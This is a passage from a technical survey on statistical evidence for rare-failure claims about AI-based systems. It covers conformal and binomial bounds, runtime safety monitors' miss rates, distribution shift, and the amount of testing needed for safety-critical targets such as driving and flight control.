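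Without a limit on the rate of unsafe cases, the developer has to assume every case is unsafe, so the miss rate becomes the failure-rate bound. Under Sinha and colleagues' safety theorem, for example, a miss rate of at most 10% gives a run at least a 90% chance of staying safe, which is far too low for an airport.

To bound how often unsafe cases occur and the monitor misses them, the developer also has to bound the rate of unsafe cases on representative demands, then multiply that bound by the bound on the miss rate. The permitted chance of error is split between the two bounds, as in the stop-sign example. The miss-rate bound should be the one that holds with high probability for the calibrated monitor. If the developer uses the bound on the average miss rate instead, the product describes an average over all the monitors that the developer might have calibrated, and the monitor in use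 may be worse.

Calibrating on failures alone may not reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a component fails on 1% of demands and the target is one unflagged failure in 100,000 demands. The monitor can then miss at most 0.1% of failures, and showing this takes 2,995 labelled failures with no misses. Ordinary operation would produce that many failures in about 300,000 demands. But by the rule of three, 300,000 demands without an unflagged failure are enough to support the target directly. As in the stop-sign example, a separate miss rate is useful mainly when failures are easier to get elsewhere, and those failures must be exchangeable with real ones.

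The calculation also leaves out accidents caused by the fallback. The threshold rule cannot simply include them, because it requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Misses meet this requirement, but accidents may not, because every extra alarm hands control to a fallback that can fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the requirement is not met, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

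*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) shows that a more cautious monitor can be less safe. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, a monitor switched from an ordinary controller to a learned safe one when the predicted safety margin became too small. To correct for overconfidence, the researchers subtracted a conformal allowance from each prediction. Of the five versions they trained, the one with the largest allowance, and so the most cautious, crashed or left the road in 22% of 50 runs. The best version did so in 2%, and the ordinary controller alone in 46%. Tabbara and colleagues think the most cautious version switched too early, in situations for which the safe controller had little training.

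### Averages over different kinds of failure

The conformal guarantee also averages over all kinds of failure. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of failures by day and 41% at night, and a tenth of all failures happen at night. Its overall miss rate is 5%, so it meets a 5% target. If half of the failures happened at night, its overall miss rate would be 21%.

Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* distinguishes two ways to strengthen a marginal guarantee. One is to make it hold for the particular calibration data the developer drew, as the high-probability limit does. The other is to make it hold within groups of inputs, such as night images. A developer can do the second by calibrating a separate threshold for each group, but every group then needs its own labelled data, as with separate failure-rate bounds.

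Separate thresholds don't help if the failures within a group change. Conformal methods for changed conditions need further assumptions, which the next section covers.

### Single steps and whole runs

A robot's monitor may check for danger many times in one run, and a guarantee for each check is much weaker than one for the whole run. If a run has 200 steps and the monitor has a 0.1% chance of a dangerous miss at each, the chance of at least one such miss during the run could be as high as 20%, or about 18% if the steps were independent.

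Tabbara and colleagues' monitor has a per-step guarantee of this kind. At each step, the true safety margin is at least as large as the corrected prediction with 94% probability. A run can last 200 steps, and a 6% chance of error at each step adds up to far more than 100%, so the per-step guarantee alone puts no useful limit on the chance of an error during a whole run. They therefore added a second stage that tests complete runs.

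Other methods get a guarantee for the whole run by reducing each run to a single score. Sinha and colleagues use the score at the first fault, because an alarm at or before that moment is enough to start the fallback in time. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a motion planner for vehicles, uses the run's largest prediction error, because if that error is within the conformal limit, the errors at all other steps are too.

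Each run counts as only one calibration case, however many steps it has, so 1,000 runs of 200 steps provide 1,000 cases. A guarantee based on these cases also applies only to runs of the same length under the same controller.

### Pass or fail outcomes

Some researchers have tried to bound a failure rate directly with training-conditional conformal prediction, a high-probability version of conformal prediction. They run the finished system several times, score each run 0 if it was safe and 1 if it was unsafe, and apply the method to the scores. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) argues that the result is not a confidence limit on the failure rate, and that three papers on safety certification wrongly present it as one. The result resembles such a limit because the method's theorem contains the same binomial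 sum as the Clopper-Pearson bound.

Their example has only two calibration runs. They choose an error level at which the method works as follows:

- If both runs were unsafe, the prediction set for the next run is "safe or unsafe".
- If at least one run was safe, the prediction set is "safe".

The theorem guarantees that, for any number E between 0 and 1, the two calibration runs have a probability of at least E² of producing a set that contains the next outcome with a probability of at least 1 − E. For example, if E is 0.9, there is at least an 81% chance of getting a set that has at least a 10% chance of containing the next outcome.

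The theorem describes how often the prediction sets are good enough and does not estimate the failure rate. Suppose that one calibration run was safe and the other unsafe, so the prediction is "safe". This does not justify 81% confidence that the next run has at least a 10% chance of being safe, or equivalently that the failure rate is at most 90%. If the true failure rate is 95%, both calibration runs will be unsafe 90% of the time, and the method will then predict "safe or unsafe", which can't be wrong. The rest of the time it will predict "safe", which is right for only 5% of future runs. The theorem still holds, since 90% is more than the guaranteed 81%, but only because the method so often predicts "safe or unsafe".

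Coppola and Mazo add that the developer must choose the error level before seeing the data. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023), one of the papers they criticise, derives the error level from the number of failures in the test.

The argument doesn't affect the binomial bound. For one failure in two runs, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives the same 90% limit at 81% confidence. The limit is valid because it comes from a rule that covers every outcome, giving 56% for no failures and 100% for two. Limits from this rule will be at or above the true failure rate at least 81% of the time, whatever that rate is. A second method in Lin and Bansal's paper uses the binomial formula directly to bound the share of starting positions from which a learned controller fails. That bound is sound if the researchers fix the set of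 starting positions before sampling from it. In such cases, Coppola and Mazo's objection changes only the justification for the number.

The argument also doesn't affect conformal thresholds for misses, provided that the developer sets the target in advance. A monitor that flags everything is the equivalent of predicting "safe or unsafe". It is useless in practice, but its miss rate is zero, so the guarantee about misses is still true. Coppola and Mazo also leave open whether another form of conformal prediction could produce a valid limit on a failure rate.

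### Later certification papers

Tabbara and colleagues repeat the disputed step in a paper from later in 2025, without discussing the objection. In the second stage of their method, they run the system n times, count the k runs that fail, and set the error level to (k + 1)/(n + 1). They conclude that the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution, although for a fixed controller and fixed conditions that probability is a single unknown number.

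Again, the error matters less than it might, because the 5th percentile of the paper's Beta distribution equals the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the probability of a safe run. The combined monitor, which used all five versions, had two failures in 50 runs, and both calculations give an upper limit of about 12% on its failure rate at 95% confidence.

An intermediate step in the proof has a more serious problem. After k failures in n test runs, it puts the probability of a safe run at (n − k)/(n + 1) or higher, without allowing for the possibility that the test produced unusually few failures by chance. A controller that fails in 2% of runs has a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, and the formula would then put its probability of a safe run at 99% or more, when it is actually 98%.

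Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, accept the objection and give a valid alternative. They divide the permitted chance of error equally among every possible number of failures in the test, from 0 to n, so the limit holds whichever number occurs, but it is looser than the binomial limit. In their simulations, with a permitted chance of error of one in a billion, the conformal limit averaged 2.80% for 1,500 samples, against 2.26% for the binomial one. With 15,000 samples, the limits were 0.84% and 0.73%. They see conformal prediction as useful for adjusting a poor model until it meets a target. To bound the error rate of a finished model, they recommend counting its failures on fresh data and applying the binomial formula.

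## What happens to a bound when operating conditions change?

Binomial bounds and conformal thresholds both assume that future demands come from the same population as the labelled ones. That assumption becomes less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners, cities redesign junctions and users find new things to ask a chatbot. Low failure rates are the most sensitive to these changes, because a small change in the mix of demands can raise the failure rate by more than the entire rate measured in testing.

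### How far a small rate can move

The total variation distance between two populations of demands is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with no overlap. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2024) proves that the average of any loss between 0 and 1 differs between two populations by at most this distance. A failure is a loss of 1, so a shift of distance t can raise the failure rate by up to t.

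A shift in operating conditions can add as much to a low failure rate as to a high one. A shift of 0.01 could raise a failure rate from 0.10 to 0.11, but it could also raise one from 0.0001 to 0.0101, about a hundred times the original. The second increase would happen if 1% of demands came from a new kind of junction that the system always got wrong.

To ensure that a bound of 0.0001 no more than doubles, a developer would have to show that the distance is at most 0.0001. Ruling out even one new kind of demand at that frequency takes about 30,000 demands without an example of it, as many as the original bound required. Real distances can be far larger. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compared prediction errors in calibration data with those in later runs of two driving simulators. The estimated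 distances were 0.14 and 0.16 when conditions had not changed, and reached 0.45 with added traffic.

A more useful limit depends on how much more common each situation has become. If no situation becomes more than G times as common, and the system fails as often within each situation as before, the overall failure rate is at most G times what it was, because each situation contributes at most G times as many failures per demand. In the earlier pedestrian example, heavy rain is six times as common in the second town, so G is 6, and the second town's failure rate is about five times the first's. The total variation distance between the two towns is 0.25, which on its own would allow a failure rate of 25%.

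The same rule limits the rate of unflagged failures if the monitor also performs as before within each situation. But a situation that never occurred in the test data has no finite G. Unlabelled logs are enough to estimate how often it rains in a new town, but not to check that the detector still works as well in rain as it did.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

After release, developers usually have plenty of inputs and scores but few correct answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating a classifier's error rate from those scores. The method uses labelled data from the old conditions to find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate. The estimated error rate under the new conditions is the share of unlabelled cases that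 fall below the same threshold. In the paper's tests, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every shift. An analyst who has complete knowledge of the old labelled population and the new inputs still can't calculate an arbitrary classifier's new error rate without an assumption that determines how the correct labels relate to the new inputs.

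A hypothetical screening programme shows the difficulty. Its AI recalls everyone whose image shows a bright spot, and the programme then moves to a region where spots are more common.

| Per 1,000 exams | Images with a spot | Cancers | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original region | 170 | 100 | 20 |
| New region, if covariate shift | 310 | 163 | 17 |
| New region, if label shift | 310 | 300 | 60 |

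Under covariate shift, a given image is as likely to show cancer as before, and the number of missed cancers falls slightly. Under label shift, cancer has become more common while tumours look the same, and the number of missed cancers triples. The new images are the same in both cases, so which shift has occurred cannot be determined from any score calculated from them.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to conformal thresholds by constructing two populations with identical inputs. In the first, all members of a class have ordinary scores, while in the second, some have much worse scores. A rule that uses no labels must behave identically in both, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so if it is cautious enough for the second population, it is needlessly cautious for the first.

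These proofs don't rule out methods that assume a particular kind of shift. For example, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows how to calculate a model's error rate in new conditions even if people selectively labelled only some of the old cases. The calculation requires covariate shift, among other assumptions, and anyone using it in a safety argument has to defend those assumptions with evidence from outside the unlabelled data.

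### A bound from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, propose an upper bound on the new error rate that needs no labels from the new conditions and rests on one simple assumption. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original one on old inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on new inputs.
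2. Measure how much more often the two disagree on new inputs than on old ones.
3. Add this difference to the original classifier's error rate on old labelled data, along with an allowance for sampling error.

The method assumes that the classifier's error rate rises by no more than its disagreement with a critic does. The critic is a simple function of the network's internal features or its outputs, trained to disagree with the classifier on new inputs while agreeing with it on old ones. If even a critic trained for this can't do it, Rosenfeld and Garg consider it unlikely that the true labels follow that pattern.

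Rosenfeld and Garg tested their bound on shifts in 11 image collections. With critics that used the network's internal features, the bound was never below the true error rate. With critics that used only its outputs, the bound held for 99% of the shifts. The threshold method of Garg and colleagues gave an estimate at or above the true error rate for only 30% of them. However, the feature-based bound was off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the threshold method. For networks trained to represent old and new inputs alike, the output-based bound held only 75% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness, because such training makes it harder for a critic to disagree with the network.

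Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The main evidence for the assumption is its record on other image shifts. The allowance for sampling error is also large, at 1.1 percentage points for 99% confidence with 100,000 old and 100,000 new images. Reducing it to 0.01 percentage points would require over a billion of each.

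### Weighting by likelihood ratio

If covariate shift holds, developers can correct a conformal threshold by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each case by its likelihood ratio, which is how common such an input is in the new conditions divided by how common it was in the old ones. If rain made up 10% of the calibration data and makes up 91% of operation, each rainy case gets a weight of 9.1 and each dry case a weight of 0.1. The developer then chooses the threshold from the weighted scores, including the next case with its own weight and the worst possible score. If the weights are right, this restores the usual average guarantee.

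Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal intervals on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created the shift by resampling, so they knew the exact weights. Ordinary conformal intervals with a target of 90% contained only 82.2% of the shifted cases, while weighted intervals contained 90.8%. The weighted results varied more from one random split to the next because a few heavily weighted cases strongly influenced the threshold.

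A common formula expresses this loss of information as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 900 of 1,000 calibration cases have a weight of 0.1 and the other 100 have a weight of 9.1, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 8,290. The effective sample size is then 1,000² / 8,290, or about 121.

If the system handled all 1,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in the old conditions is 0.3% at 95% confidence. With only 121 cases and no failures, the bound would be about 2.5%, which is still slightly too low for the new conditions. Only 100 of the cases were rainy, so the bound for rain is just under 3%. Rain makes up 91% of the new demands, so it contributes 2.7% to the new bound. Multiplying the old bound by a G of 9.1 also gives 2.7%.

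Tibshirani and colleagues describe the formula as a heuristic. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives the exact spread of the results for large samples and finds that the spread also depends on which cases have the large weights. If the rare failures all happen in rain, the 1,000 cases are equivalent to only about 110 by this calculation. Precision improves at the usual rate only if the average squared weight is finite. With more extreme weights, a tenfold gain in precision might take 1,000 times as much data instead of 100.

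Weighting can't help with conditions that are missing from the calibration data. If none of the cases were recorded in snow, there are no snow cases to give more weight to.

Developers must also estimate the weights and justify the assumption of covariate shift. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues tested how much these requirements matter in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (2025). Their method multiplies each calibration case's loss by its weight, then accepts a threshold only if a statistical test shows with 95% confidence that the weighted average loss is below the target. The guarantee therefore covers the threshold in use, not an average over thresholds. Rejection sampling, an older alternative, randomly discards cases so that the rest resemble the new conditions. In the rain example, it would keep about 110 of the 1,000 cases.

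Almeida and colleagues set a fraud detector to flag at most 5% of legitimate cases. They divided bank records into groups by customers' credit risk, in a way that guaranteed covariate shift, and calibrated on two groups to control the false alarm rate in the third. When they ignored the shift, the detector was too cautious for low- and medium-risk customers. For high-risk customers, the 95th percentile of the false alarm rate across repeated calibrations was about 10%, twice the target. Weighting to correct for the shift brought this percentile within the target for all but the medium-risk group, where it was about a quarter of a percentage point too high, probably because of errors in the estimated weights.

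They then calibrated an image classifier on a mixture of six kinds of picture, such as photographs, sketches and paintings, and applied it to one kind at a time. Covariate shift was not guaranteed in this test, and the weighted methods missed their target error rate for four of the six kinds, though weighting still brought the error rate closer to the target. Almeida and colleagues warn that using data more efficiently can make the violations worse, because it makes the method less conservative without correcting the error in its assumption.

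*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares both approaches with a weighted threshold set at a stricter level and determines which of the three gives the tightest valid result. All three still assume covariate shift.

### Weighting by age

When developers know that conditions are drifting but can't estimate likelihood ratios, they can fix the weights in advance, for example by giving older cases less weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber et al., 2022) gives a guarantee for this method that holds for any shift but includes a penalty, a weighted sum of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if a calibration case swapped places with the new one.

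Farinhas and colleagues extend this to conformal risk control. They simulated a series of 2,000 cases, each with up to ten correct labels, and set a target of missing at most 20% of those labels. When the relationship between inputs and labels changed abruptly at two points, the standard method missed 24.6%. A version that gave each past case 1% less weight than the one after it missed 19.6%. When the relationship changed gradually, the standard method missed 22.5% and the weighted version missed 18.2%.

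Weights that shrink by 1% per case would not work for rare failures. They add up to at most 99, however long the series, so the threshold rule can't support a target below 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. A target of 0.1% needs weights that add up to at least 999, so the developer has to rely on much older cases.

The penalty is a further obstacle because it can exceed a low target. If cases are independent and the distribution moves by at most 0.00001 per case, the penalty for the same weights can be as high as 0.002, which is small next to a target of 0.2 but 20 times a target of 0.0001. The developer also usually doesn't know how fast the distribution is moving. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation distance without knowing the probability densities.

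*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) reduces the penalty by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance is often much smaller because it reflects only differences that change the share of scores below some threshold. The developer still has to justify an upper limit on this distance.

### Adaptive conformal inference

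If the system learns the right answer soon after each prediction, it can adjust its caution as it runs. Gibbs and Candès introduced this approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Let δ be the target error rate and δ_t the error level that the method uses to set its threshold at step t. After each step, it updates the level to

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the last prediction was wrong and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. An error lowers the level and makes the next prediction more cautious, while a correct prediction relaxes it slightly. The average error rate approaches δ over time whatever happens to the inputs.

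*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream of data. An error rate that averages 1% over a day could be 24% in one hour and zero in the other 23. If that hour is the evening rush, a guarantee about the daily average gives passengers little protection.

The update rule limits how long a run of errors can last. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the number of errors in the first T checks is at most 0.1T + 21, so the first 23 checks could all be wrong. But δ_t rises during periods without errors, which makes the monitor less cautious. A car that left an empty motorway for a busy town would therefore arrive with its monitor at its least cautious. After 400 checks without an error, δ_t would have risen from 0.1 to 0.3, and the next 67 checks could all be wrong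 before the method reached its most cautious setting.

Very low targets cause a different problem. With a target of 0.0001 and the same step size, a single error pushes δ_t below zero, and the method must then allow for errors of any size. A monitor that used this method would sound its alarm on nearly 10,000 consecutive checks.

Lin and colleagues built a collision monitor on this method. It predicts a vehicle's path five steps ahead, calculates the safety margin, subtracts an allowance that the adaptive rule sets, and raises an alarm if the result is negative. They also tested a version with incremental learning, which trains extra prediction models on situations where the original model made large errors and switches between the models. In the tests, one simulated car drove around a square hallway using laser range measurements, and another raced in traffic. The table shows the most severe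 changes they tested.

| Change in conditions | Monitor | Violations caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 5 of 21 laser beams missing | Standard conformal | 56% | 85% |
| | Adaptive | 56% | 92% |
| | Adaptive, with incremental learning | 94% | 76% |
| Hallway, noisy laser readings | Standard conformal | 90% | 79% |
| | Adaptive | 96% | 61% |
| | Adaptive, with incremental learning | 98% | 79% |
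| Racing, up to 5 other cars instead of 1 | Standard conformal | 90% | 67% |
| | Adaptive | 97% | 54% |
| | Adaptive, with incremental learning | 98% | 59% |

When laser beams were missing, the adaptive monitor missed 44% of the safety violations even though its error rate stayed within the guaranteed limits. That error rate is the share of all checks in which the allowance is too small, and most checks happen nowhere near a collision. Incremental learning largely fixed this problem, but it changes the monitor during use, so a miss rate measured beforehand no longer applies.

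Lin and colleagues also proved that if the monitor raises no alarm throughout a period, the vehicle is safe on average for at least about 90% of steps. The observed share of safe steps stayed above this bound but dropped suddenly where the vehicle reached difficult places such as sharp corners.

Lin and colleagues compared their adaptive monitor with robust conformal prediction, which gives a guarantee for each prediction as long as the shift stays within a chosen distance. For a 10% error rate, that distance must be below 0.1, but the estimated distances were above 0.1 in every setting, including those where conditions had not changed. The adaptive method doesn't assume a limit on the shift, but it needs prompt and accurate feedback. In the study, the monitor was assumed to have the exact positions of the vehicle and all obstacles. In real use, when a monitor triggers an emergency stop,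 it may be impossible to tell whether a collision would have followed.

### Averages that hold while classes fail

An average can also look acceptable after a shift while some kinds of case fail completely. Sharma and Dutta (2026) examined this in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, using CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of vision-language models that classify images by matching them to text labels. They set conformal thresholds on ordinary photos in 1,000 categories so that the set of suggested labels would contain the right one 90% of the time. They then applied the thresholds to about 50 sketches of each category.

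The sets contained the right label for about 86% of the sketches, slightly below the target. But in 10–12% of the categories, they contained it less than 70% of the time. This would almost never happen by chance if every category met the target. In the worst categories, the sets never contained the right label. If one of those categories grew from 0.1% to 10% of the images, the overall rate would fall from 86% to about 77%.

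Data from the photos barely predicted which categories would fail on sketches. For CLIP, a category's results on sketches had a correlation of 0.14 with its accuracy on photos and 0.70 with its accuracy on sketches. Setting a separate threshold for each category using photos improved the results on photos but not in the worst categories of sketches. A method that used unlabelled sketches brought the average back to 89–90% but left the worst categories at zero. Larger models classified more sketches correctly, but about as many categories fell below 70% as with smaller ones.

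Raising the target from 90% to 99.9% didn't solve the problem either. Coverage in CLIP's worst category rose only to 31%, even though its sets then contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 possible labels. Sharma and Dutta measured whether the sets contained the right label. They didn't measure harm, and they didn't test on driving or medical images.

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, found a similar pattern in medical models, where prediction sets contained the right label often enough on average but not for a particular disease. Their method identifies diseases at risk, gives them separate thresholds and defers some cases. When they moved from one collection of skin images to another, the method's sets contained the right label for an average of 97.0% of accepted cases in the worst disease class, compared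 with 92.6% and 86.4% for two recent methods. The formal guarantee requires accepted cases of each protected disease to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the evidence for the new collection is this test result rather than the guarantee.

Of the methods Sharma and Dutta tested, only those using labelled sketches substantially improved the worst categories. With 15 labelled sketches per category, or 15,000 in total, the figure for CLIP's worst category rose to about 53%, and with all the labelled data available for calibration it reached 75%. Han and colleagues give a formula for the minimum number of labels needed for a guarantee in every category. For 1,000 categories, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the minimum is 101 labelled cases per category from the new conditions. For a 99.9% target, the minimum is about 10,600 per category, or more than 10 million in total.

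## How much evidence does a rare-failure claim need?

The table shows how many demands a test must include to support limits from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in a billion. The counts come from the binomial formula, and those below the top row are rounded.

| Limit on failures per demand | 95% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, one failure | 99% confidence, no failures | 99% confidence, one failure |
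|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 | 6,636 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 46,000 | 66,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 460,000 | 660,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 46 million | 66 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 460 million | 660 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 4.6 billion | 6.6 billion |

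A single failure raises the requirement by 58% at 95% confidence and by 44% at 99%.

A regulator can set the required strength of evidence by how bad a mistake would be. Kaur supposes a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator then needs 915 clean trials for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. These counts are about twice those for 99% confidence in the table. They match the number of trials needed to distinguish a model with the given harm rate from one with half that rate, which is harder than distinguishing it from a model that never fails.

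### Starting again after a failure

Some safety-critical systems can meet the requirement in the top row. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear operator that offered to show that a reactor's shutdown software would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The plan was to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the number needed for 99% confidence. The parties agreed that the operator's simulator produced representative demands and that testers could tell whether the system had handled each one correctly. The target was modest because the plant had other protection, including a simpler backup.

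If the system failed during the test, the regulator would insist on a repair, and the parties would have to decide the length of the next test. One proposal was to repeat the same test and disregard the demands the system had handled correctly before the failure. Littlewood and Wright show that this is not always cautious, because it also disregards the failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing a test of 4,603 demands. If the repairs don't change that failure rate, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is nearly 10%.

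Their alternative counts every demand and failure since testing began. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system needs another 5,635 demands without a failure. If it comes on demand 4,000, the system needs another 2,635. The rule assumes that the repair did not make the system worse. This assumption is harder to defend for a neural network than for a program with one corrected line, because retraining can change the network's output on any input.

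### Flight-control targets

Flight-control systems need much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they note that developers can rarely afford more than ten. Demonstrating the target with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years with 10,000 copies.

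Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If it receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But flight-control software receives at least ten inputs a second. At that rate, the permitted failure probability is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the expected wait is still over a million years. A vision system that processes ten images a second has the same problem.

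Some engineers hoped to avoid such tests by extrapolating from a program's repair history. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini made a parallel argument in the same year, based on the chance that a system will keep working. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean demands, the chance that the next m demands will also be clean is

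(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

A system that has run for a year without a failure has only about an even chance of getting through a second year without one. To be 99% sure that the next year will be failure-free, the assessor would need about 99 failure-free years of evidence.

Simulation can reduce the number of trials needed. According to *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate rare AI failures, ordinary sampling takes about 100/p trials to estimate a failure probability p. Subset simulation breaks the path to failure into stages, each with a probability of about 0.1 given the one before. With 1,000 samples per stage, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 6,000 trials instead of 100 million. But the method needs a measure of how close each case came to failing, and the result applies only to inputs the simulator generates.

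### Hoeffding's inequality and the exact bound

The wrong formula can make even a realistic target unattainable. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1. If testers observe no failures, it requires

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

trials, where ε is the limit on the failure rate and δ is the permitted chance of error. The exact binomial requirement is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. For a limit of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 million trials and the binomial formula 4,603. For one in a billion, the figures are 2.3 × 10¹⁸ and 4.6 × 10⁹, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 500 million times as many. Its margin of error is wide enough for an event that happens half the time, and rare failures vary much less than that.

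*Bounding the Black Box* recommends using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples developers need for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but it doesn't give the number. The inequality requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years to collect at a million per second.

The paper uses an automatic emergency braking system as its example but reports no test data. The procedure takes images in which the network has correctly detected a pedestrian and randomly alters each one to imitate effects such as glare or a scratched lens. For each image, it estimates the chance that an alteration causes an error, and it then averages these estimates. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error, which would be 0.0015 for a million images.

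Hoeffding also published a sharper version of the inequality that accounts for how close the average is to zero. If the average were exactly zero, this version would require only 4.6 billion images, the same as the binomial formula. But the procedure would still exclude every image that the network gets wrong before any alteration. The paper also doesn't explain how to convert a failure rate per image into the target, which is a failure rate per hour.

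### Finding failures to test a monitor on

Because a miss rate is a share of failures, a reliable component provides few cases for testing its monitor. If the component fails once in 100,000 demands, it takes about 30 million demands to produce 299 failures, the minimum for showing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) used a driving simulator to produce failures more quickly. Their system, FAME, turns written safety rules into small monitoring programs. The tested rule required a camera-based detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenarios without signalling a problem, and the monitor caught 29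 of these failures.

The observed miss rate is 6.5%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 21.4%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 19%. Yang and Wang calculate an interval for the false alarm rate, which was zero in the 100 ordinary scenarios and could be as high as 3.6%, but not for the miss rate. A failure-rate bound that used 6.5% instead of 19% would be too low by a factor of nearly three.

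In both missed failures, the detector confidently identified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute the misses to a gap in the written rules and suggest adding a rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor on the road could not apply that rule without knowing that the object was a pedestrian. Any revised monitor would also need testing on new failures, because the existing 31 would have influenced its design.

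### Staged and real failures

The interval for FAME's miss rate accounts for chance only within the researchers' own set of scenarios. Suppose the monitor catches every failure except those in which the detector confidently mislabels a pedestrian. Its miss rate is then the share of failures that are of this kind. That share was 2 in 31 in the test, but it depended on the weather and obstructions the researchers chose. If confident mislabelling caused a third of failures on real roads, the monitor would miss a third of failures there.

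This is similar to Popov and Strigini's objection to testing a checker with planted faults. A developer can partly address it by measuring the miss rate separately for each cause of failure and weighting the results by how common each cause is in incident records. But those records may omit the failures nobody noticed, which are the ones a monitor is most needed to catch.

Real failures can be hard to identify even with complete logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that, to judge whether a monitor was right to intervene, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, including how other road users might have reacted. The answer depends on the model used to simulate those events, and the paper's own calculations do not allow for errors in that model.

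### Why video frames are not independent trials

In one of Yang and Wang's scenarios, the simulated car turned towards a low sun and the detector missed a pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames, which counts as one failure.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. A system's inputs can enter a range that causes failures and stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state, making another failure more likely. Finally, conditions can become steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

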